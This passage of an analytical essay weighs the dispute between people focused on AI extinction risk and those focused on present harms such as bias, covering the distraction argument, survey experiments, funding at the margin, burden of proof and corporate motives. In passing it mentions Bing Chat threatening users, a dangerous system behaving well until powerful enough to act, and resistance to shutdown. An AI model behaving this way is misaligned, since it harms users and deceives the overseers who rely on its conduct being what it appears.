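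How much values affect the ranking of harms depends on the probability of extinction. At 20%, a longtermist, a person who counts only the living and a person who gives injustice ten times the usual weight would all rank extinction at or near the top, and only someone who treats rights as absolute would clearly refuse to. At one in a million, the expected toll among people now alive is 8,200, and the longtermist is almost alone in ranking extinction first. Values divide people most at probabilities between these two, including the sceptics' 0.12%, where a moderate extra weight for injustice can move unjust present harms above extinction. To find out whether they disagree about values, a critic and a forecaster could each say what they would rank first if the other's probability were correct.

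## The claim that one concern takes attention and money from the other

People can rank AI's dangers differently without getting in each other's way, provided that work on one danger costs the other nothing. Many in the present-harms camp think it costs a great deal. Their distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Nature's editors made it in 2023, and Ethan Mollick's 2026 complaint about talk of doom was a version of it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

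1. Attention, money and political time are limited.
2. Existential risk is taking a growing share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. It would do more good there.

The conclusion is that people should give existential risk less attention.

Critics often express this claim as a reproach. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article about AI and the global South, describes the focus on existential risk as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Roytburg and Miller summarise a similar charge as "deferred justice", meaning that fairness must wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. But the first three premises are factual or causal. Someone can care deeply about a person the police wrongly arrested and still think that a grant for extinction research took nothing from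 that person. Only the claim about doing more good involves values, and even that depends partly on what the money could achieve.

### Whether existential risk is taking a growing share

Nobody disputes that a government's budget for a given year is limited. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that institutions also have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But the total money and attention that a society devotes to AI can grow. If warnings of extinction persuade a parliament to set up its first committee on AI, present harms may get more hearings than before, even if most of the committee's hearings are about extinction.

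People now discuss existential risk from AI in places where hardly anyone did before 2023. *Big bang, low bar* mentions the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, give more examples. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech in September 2023. A year later the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing.

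Bareis and colleagues give a weaker example when they say that the ties between Vice President JD Vance and two investors, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, helped bring existential risk into the centre of American policy. Andreessen has called the arguments for existential risk untestable and wants AI developed faster, so his influence probably had the opposite effect.

These cases show that existential risk gained political attention, but not how large a share of that attention it received or what it displaced. A House of Lords committee, however, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

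AI safety and AI ethics are research fields of about the same size. Among the conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller classified, 2,874 were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Much of the safety work has nothing to do with extinction, so existential risk accounts for well under half of these papers. But conference papers are a poor guide to private funding or to what ministers discuss.

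### Whether present harms would otherwise get it

The third premise depends on what people would have done if they had never worried about extinction, which nobody can observe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the ways critics think the distraction happens. One is that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and this gives readers a reason to check the evidence for the conclusion.

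Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on legislation is mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, although it came out at the height of the public debate about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it ignored smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues take the veto as a sign that politicians were not neglecting present harms. But the following year California passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination. SB 53 makes the veto a weaker example, though it doesn't prove that legislators would otherwise have spent the time on discrimination.

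Funding for work on present harms also seems to have held up, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. These sums are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show whether the foundations would have given more if catastrophic risk had drawn less attention. Foundations also often take months to decide on a grant, so a decline could appear later.

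Google searches show a similar pattern. Most of the best-known critics and organisations in AI ethics attracted at least as much search interest after the spring of 2023 as before. In one statistical model of those searches, a rise in interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright, more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and little clear change in most other topics. The model assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a single news story can mention both.

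The best evidence that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with the wider harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That explanation is reasonable, but most of the roundtables on risk still went to one set of concerns. However, the summit might not have happened at all without the fear of catastrophe.

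The third premise is therefore most plausible where somebody has already set aside a fixed amount for AI, such as places on a summit agenda, staff at a government AI institute or an afternoon of a committee's time. It is least plausible for private donors who began funding AI work because they worry about extinction. If they stopped worrying about AI, many would probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war before work on biased hiring software.

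### What Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

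One group in each study read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

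The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
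| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, as expected, and in Study 1 they also made people more worried about immediate harm. The only result that looks like distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in worry about immediate harm in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which is consistent with a small fall but not one as large as 0.42. The measures also differed, as participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

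In every group in Study 3, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. So the warnings did not displace people's main concerns. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a frightened public forgets about bias and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could give every danger a higher rating, whereas a foundation that awards a grant to one applicant has less money left for the others. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, but they tested the distraction hypothesis with the ratings.

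The experiments also did not test how distraction would probably happen in a newsroom, where an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a wrongful arrest. The existential group was compared with a control group that read nothing, so its members did not miss any story that the control group saw. Reading five headlines once also cannot reproduce months of coverage or show whom a minister agrees to meet. The experiments took place more than two years before the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

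Hoes put the result cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments support that conclusion for public concern, but not for money or political time.

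### The reverse argument

Some people in the existential-risk camp make the opposite complaint, that work on present harms draws effort away from preventing extinction or leaves the public complacent. The claim about effort needs the same kind of evidence as the distraction argument. Anyone who tells the present-harms camp that attention can grow should accept that reply to the claim about effort too.

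Some evidence counts against the complacency argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, but that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. If so, the existential-risk camp might gain support by talking more about present harms. But fixing a harm could reduce concern even if talking about it raises concern, and the complacency argument is mainly about what happens once AI products seem to work well.

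*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes this argument about technical research. It calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and officials can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow a system's release while such a problem remains unsolved. On this view, solving legible problems could do more harm than good, because it brings the release forward while problems that leaders and officials don't understand remain.

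The argument depends on companies holding back products with visible faults, which they do only sometimes. Google did so in February 2024, when it took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But that was one feature, and companies routinely sell chatbots that they know make mistakes. If a company would have released a system anyway, fixing the fault protects users without making the release happen sooner.

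### Could preventing small accidents backfire?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a more general version. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

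1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would give up.

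Even if failure is not certain, a safety measure can raise expected deaths. Suppose a system without the measure will fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, it either never fails or fails later and kills 100,000. The measure reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below 10%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety could become reliable enough, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. They add that a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems are very powerful, even if safety usually stays ahead of danger.

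Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens. A third is that people might learn enough from the first failure to prevent worse ones. This reply can also support the argument, because people could learn the same lesson from a smaller failure.

The claim that safety measures make AI more powerful before it fails is weak when applied to most work on present harms. The three philosophers exempt sterilising surgical instruments from their argument, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Similarly, giving rejected job applicants a right of appeal protects people without helping anyone build a stronger system. The argument is stronger against methods that make AI more reliable and so easier to sell. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers reduces offensive replies, but it also helped make chatbots a commercial success.

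The philosophers who proposed the four survival stories make a related political argument with an example in which a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The philosophers suggest "accident leveraging", or using an accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

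In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also think the plan could easily fail. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to act, giving no warning.

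Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they do not recommend causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to prepare to respond effectively when one happens. This answers most of the ethical objection, but it also makes the proposal much less of a challenge to work on present harms, because someone can try to prevent every accident and still have a draft law ready in case one happens.

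### Why the largest problem may not deserve the next dollar

The last premise of the distraction argument is that resources would do more good if spent on present harms. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, replies that governments can and should address both. That is surely right as a general policy, but it doesn't help an official with one vacancy decide whom to hire. Ashby also says that nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes of women get too little attention, which is itself a judgement about where more effort should go.

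To decide where the next dollar should go, a funder needs to know how much harm a problem causes, how much of that harm extra work would prevent (its tractability), and how much others already spend on it. The figures below are invented, and their units of expected harm already include whatever weight the funder gives to future people or injustice.

| | Present harm | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
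| Expected harm | 100,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
| Current spending per year | $100 million | $500 million |
| Share of harm that 1% more spending prevents | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Harm that the next $1 million prevents | 100 units | 40 units |

The extinction risk is ten times as important, but the next million dollars does two and a half times as much good if the funder spends it on the present harm. If other funders raise spending on the present harm to $400 million, another million increases that spending by only 0.25% and prevents about 25 units. The extinction risk then becomes the better choice, although neither problem's importance has changed.

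The result still depends on forecasts. If the funder thought extinction three times as likely, the next million spent on reducing that risk would prevent 120 units instead of 40, and that spending would come first at the original budget levels. So the example doesn't favour either camp. It shows that a person can consistently believe that extinction would be worse, that it deserves the larger total budget, and that the next grant should go to fairness research.

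Each camp has reason to question how tractable the other's problem is. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, which is that engineers may not know how to turn a demand for justice or inclusion into changes to a model. That objection applies much less to a ban on arrests based only on face recognition, because the ban requires no change to any model. The present-harms camp can reply that nobody knows whether existing safety research would work on a superintelligent system, because there is none to test it on.

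### Measures that serve both concerns, and one that divides them

Some policies would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk, so their supporters don't have to agree first on whether one concern distracts from the other. How much each camp gets depends on the details of the policy.

- **Incident reporting.** Reports of wrongful arrests, fraud and AI agents breaking into computer systems could go to the same office. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers only a narrow group of them, so the present-harms camp would want a wider duty.
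- **Outside testing.** Independent testers with access to a model could check whether it discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons. They would need different experts for the two jobs, and a small budget might pay for only one.
- **Liability.** Making firms pay for damage gives them a reason to prevent fraud and discrimination as well as smaller failures of control, though it does less about extinction.

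Swoboda and colleagues discuss a stronger claim, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI becomes dangerous through people's carelessness, greed or malice, so measures against those failings would also prevent catastrophes, and research on AI takeover needs little funding of its own. They reply that somebody has to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. They also point out that many researchers who each behave reasonably could together produce dangerous results. The argument is a good reason to start with measures that address both concerns, but not to rely on them alone.

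Their example of a trade-off is data governance. Removing biased and abusive material from training data might reduce present harms, but someone worried about extinction might think it does nothing to prevent a loss of control. The two concerns compete for effort here, because cleaning the data doesn't make extinction more likely.

The two concerns could conflict over help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using anger about rapid job losses, rather than about accidents, to build an international movement for a ban on advanced AI research. This strategy requires workers to feel the losses first. In the short run, they write, it might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that would reduce the harm, including labour protections, taxes on AI and payments such as a universal basic income. The present-harms camp would be asking a government to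 protect the same workers. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the plan would work. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed to stop it, and the best example of successful resistance the three offer is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. They also argue that unrest in the United States would have little influence on Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to remove once firms depend on it. If these objections are right, the existential-risk camp has nothing to gain from leaving displaced workers without help.

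## Disagreement about who decides and who must prove what

Two people could agree about the forecast, the definitions and the size of each harm, and still disagree about policy because one of them rejects the rules for deciding or the people who decide. Stasis theory classes this as a dispute about procedure, as when a defendant argues that a court has no authority to try the case. In the AI dispute, people object to the rule about who must prove what, the choice of witnesses, and the motives of the companies that testify.

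### Who has to supply the proof

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company has trained a model and nobody can tell whether it would help someone make a deadly virus. The company can release the model if critics must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe.

Both camps usually want companies to carry the burden of proof. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework it released with two other campaign groups, would make companies prove at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, takes a similar view and quotes the framework's argument that the work would otherwise fall on "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users". A rejected job applicant, for example, can't inspect the program that rejected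 her.

On the catastrophic-risk side, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments cannot treat the most powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe", because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. It calls for developers to submit a safety case, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. A safety case is a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the risks will stay within limits set by the government.

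Supporters of such rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. In that form, the principle removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't assign a burden of proof to anyone. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and interprets it as requiring people who want to build human-level AI to show that the risks are manageable.

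*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws an argument for that step from Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice, written when New Zealand tried to continue its case over French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party threatening the damage should carry the burden of proof because it may hold most of the information about that damage. AI developers are in a similar position. The paper also describes a weaker reading of the principle, which permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to. Even that reading could help a country defend its AI rules against a trade-law complaint.

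If developers bear the burden of proof, it is hard to decide how much proof is enough. Nobody can prove that a system will never do harm, so a demand for certainty would amount to a ban. *Affirmative safety* (2024) instead proposes requiring evidence that risks are below thresholds set by a regulator, including evidence about a company's security and its readiness for emergencies. This makes the demand workable, but people will then argue about the thresholds. The camps would also want different things proved. For example, a safety case about weapons and loss of control might leave out discrimination.

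Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about AI's future can still accept a rule requiring safety cases, because a company can more easily show that a weak system is safe than a powerful one. A critic who thinks the technology is mostly hype should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden on companies.

Many critics also want proof from the people who warn of catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in the 81 papers they reviewed, and think regulators need to know whether the futures these claims describe are plausible. A critic can consistently ask forecasters for reasons to believe their forecasts and ask companies for reasons to think the products they release to the public are safe, because these are separate claims. The critic can also conclude that neither group has given enough. A failure to prove the forecasts would not show that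 the products are safe.

### The call for evidence and the case against waiting

Others want governments to hold back until there is better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Demands for better evidence can therefore block action on either present harms or catastrophic risk.

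Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more careful version of this argument in 2024, writing that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". One good reason is that a premature rule may do nothing useful and be hard to repeal. Another is that officials need to know the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do. Restricting a chatbot protects nobody, for example, if everything it gives a would-be poisoner is also in a library book.

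Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Developers can train a model not to state a prejudice openly, but subtler associations persist and are harder to measure. A good record can also mislead. Nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger led engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

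The law can make this worse. If an engineer describes a danger in an email, an injured customer's lawyer may later use the email as evidence, so companies have a reason to keep such warnings out of writing. When they do, regulators lack the evidence they were waiting for.

Casper and colleagues try to escape this circle by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for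 whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and Britain and the United States had one each.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. A duty to register a model is hardly "highly committal", and many supporters of evidence-based policy also want more testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. The computer scientist Dawn Song signed both Bommasani's article and the one by Bengio and colleagues. The two sides still disagree about whether to restrict training or release before the evidence is available. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding sometimes justifies delaying substantive rules, so their argument gives little support to a pause.

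They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. The comparison shows that such calls can be a delaying tactic, but not that today's are. When a cancer doctor urged Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence about smoking, large studies had already linked it to lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable data about extinction from AI.

Bengio and colleagues propose a compromise in which governments now write strict rules that take effect only if AI reaches specified capabilities. A sceptic who expects AI to fall short of those capabilities has little reason to oppose such rules. But the rules protect people only if tests detect the capability before it causes a disaster.

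### Whose experience counts

Evidence of harm depends partly on who collects it. Casper and colleagues give the example of India, where discrimination often follows caste, religion or language. Researchers who test a model only for the racial and gender biases familiar in the West would miss much of this discrimination, and officials could take the missing evidence to mean there was no harm.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compares whom three texts would put in charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a long-established organisation that warns of extinction.

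| Text | What to fear | Who should steer AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's *The Problem* | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Governments, through a coordinated halt |
| Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Stagnation and regulation | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| DAIR Institute's *Research Philosophy* | Technology that deepens inequality | The communities it affects |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless society adopts the remedy they favour. That is an odd criticism, since someone who says a bridge will fall unless engineers repair it doesn't think the collapse is inevitable. Their comparison of views on who should hold authority is more useful, but it uses only one text per group, so it illustrates the positions without showing how common they are. The texts also differ in purpose. DAIR's sets out how to do research, so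 the fact that it doesn't mention extinction proves little.

DAIR involves community members in its research, from choosing the problem to publishing the results, and holds that they should be paid. One reason to work this way is that affected people know things that tests leave out. A man arrested because of a false face-recognition match knows whether police checked his alibi and how long it took to clear his name, which a test of the software's accuracy doesn't measure. But no one can learn from his experience whether a future system would resist being shut down.

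People have a claim to be heard about risks that others impose on them, even if they have no special knowledge of them. Everyone therefore has standing in the debate about extinction, including people in countries with no AI industry and no influence over American or Chinese law. This makes it hard to justify leaving the matter to technical experts, and Oldenburg and Papyshev think MIRI's proposal moves in that direction. The existential-risk camp can answer that a treaty between governments would give the public more say than a race between companies does.

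*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) suggests using juries of scientists from outside the field, on the grounds that safety researchers and sceptics are both biased. Such juries would reduce the influence of professional interests, but they would still exclude people affected by AI, such as the man who was arrested.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raised the question of who decides in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), soon after Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They call the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argue that only a "sociotechnical" approach can limit current and potential dangers. This approach means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, that would include the open internet connection and the people affected as well as the model's behaviour.

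Lazar and Nelson also point out that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that handled harms from current products. They do not dismiss catastrophic risk, and the institute that grew out of the taskforce has at least partly addressed their concern. It works on loss of control, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find that its agenda also includes misuse, bias and societal resilience.

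### What the companies' motives can show

Many critics think warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "openly regulatory interference". The AI Now Institute and its partners accuse industry leaders of warning about extinction in public while lobbying in private against meaningful accountability.

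Bristow and colleagues list ways a company can benefit from warning about catastrophic AI risk. The warnings make its products sound powerful, which attracts investors, and give its executives influence over policy. They can also focus new rules on future systems rather than on today's products and the disputes over copyright and surveillance.

The crudest version of the charge is that executives are lying. A stronger one doesn't require anybody to lie:

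1. Some sincere beliefs about AI are more useful to companies than others.
2. Companies choose whom to hire, fund and send to meet ministers.
3. People who hold the useful beliefs therefore get more of a hearing.
4. As a result, the public hears more warnings, and more remedies that suit the companies, than the evidence alone would produce.

Bristow and colleagues similarly say that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But whether others profit from the advocates' proposals has no bearing on whether the advocates are right about the risks.

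Even the strong version can only reduce the weight of the companies' testimony. The rule for updating a belief on a warning is:

odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that other evidence has led you to estimate a 5% chance that the danger is real. An independent scientist would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so their warning raises your estimate to 32%. A company that profits from alarm would warn you 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning raises your estimate only to 7%. If you distrust the company completely and think it is just as likely to warn you either way, your estimate stays at 5%. The warning would lower your estimate only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was not real.

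The usual reply is that many people who warn of catastrophic risk have no stake in the companies. Bengio and his 24 co-authors all listed a university, research institute or think tank as their affiliation, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. This rebuts the idea of a corporate plot, but it doesn't fully answer the stronger charge. At least five of the 25 disclosed links to AI companies, such as founding one or advising Google DeepMind. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most academic computer scientists have at some point taken money or a job from large technology firms.

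Those ties are an equally good reason to distrust reassurance. In earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, the threatened industries played down the danger. Casper and colleagues question the other side's motives, saying that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 call for evidence had undisclosed links to companies. Some of them have since disclosed such links in print. The links are a reason to read the call more carefully, but they don't make its standard of evidence wrong.

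The AI companies' motives are a much better argument when the question is who should write the rules. A judge who owns shares in a company must step aside from its case, even if nobody proves that the judge would be biased. Karpf and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, can therefore support regulation while opposing letting the AI companies design it.

There is some evidence that the danger is real. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international summits and identified 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate influence. The count suggests that attempts at influence are common, but an article describing one doesn't establish that it changed a law.

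*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly and firms know more than their regulators, but that this doesn't make all regulation futile. Weeramantry also places the burden of proof on firms because they know more. A developer's safety case therefore needs checking by outsiders whose access the developer cannot withdraw. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require such access from the start of a model's development.

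### Ordinary risk management

Sætra and Danaher propose that the camps borrow a procedure that most large companies use. Participants list the risks and judge how likely and how damaging each one is, and how much better they could control it. They then place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. In Sætra and Danaher's tentative version, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact.

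There are four ways to respond to each risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could treat bias by testing and correcting its software. It could transfer the cost of mistakes to an insurer, but society can't transfer the risk of extinction to anyone. A pause on training would terminate the activity, at least for a time. Effort should be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. A chemical company can similarly prevent spills this year while planning to replace a business model that depends on carbon.

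Under this procedure, a critic can list extinction as a risk without agreeing to spend anything on it, because "tolerate" is an acceptable response. Its weakness is that the grid requires an estimate of likelihood, which is what people dispute. The procedure also has no obvious place for a violation of rights that leaves nobody worse off.

Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would help draw up a shared list of risks, since these critics consider talk of existential risk a distraction or a cover for a harmful ideology. Some scholars regard any ranking of risks as political, because whoever draws up the list decides which futures deserve attention. Letting affected people help write the list would meet part of that objection. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides might cooperate on particular measures, such as audits of algorithms, even without a shared list.

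*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks on one scale. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome and all 24 more than 5%. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable.

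These figures are hard to take literally, because they would imply at least a 78% chance of one or more catastrophes if the risks were independent. Either the risks overlap heavily or the estimates are too high, and the study acknowledges that biases may have inflated them.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two other numbers: belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

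If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could all have stars. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then:

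belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Lohn shows that both groups could nevertheless have the same belief:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
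| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. But nobody asked the forecasters for such figures, and Lohn infers from their arguments that their beliefs did differ. The worried group cited the precedent of more intelligent beings driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments, which Lohn takes as a sign that the two groups handled ignorance differently.

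The method also shows how much depends on what experts mean. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If each is ignorant about the rest, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If instead each is certain that there will otherwise be no catastrophe, the calculation has three parts:

- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
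- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

One rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Another discards it and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2% for both. The same two experts' judgments can therefore produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose.

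Lohn calls the variety of rules an important shortcoming and admits that the inputs are still guesses. The practical recommendation is that officials who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

In Lohn's example, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof, not on the two groups' 250-fold disagreement about probability. If people who warn of the danger must prove it, the relevant number is belief, which at 0.05% is far too low for either group to meet that burden. If developers must prove safety, the relevant number is plausibility, which at 50% or more is too high for them to do so on either group's figures.

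## Which of these disputes evidence can settle

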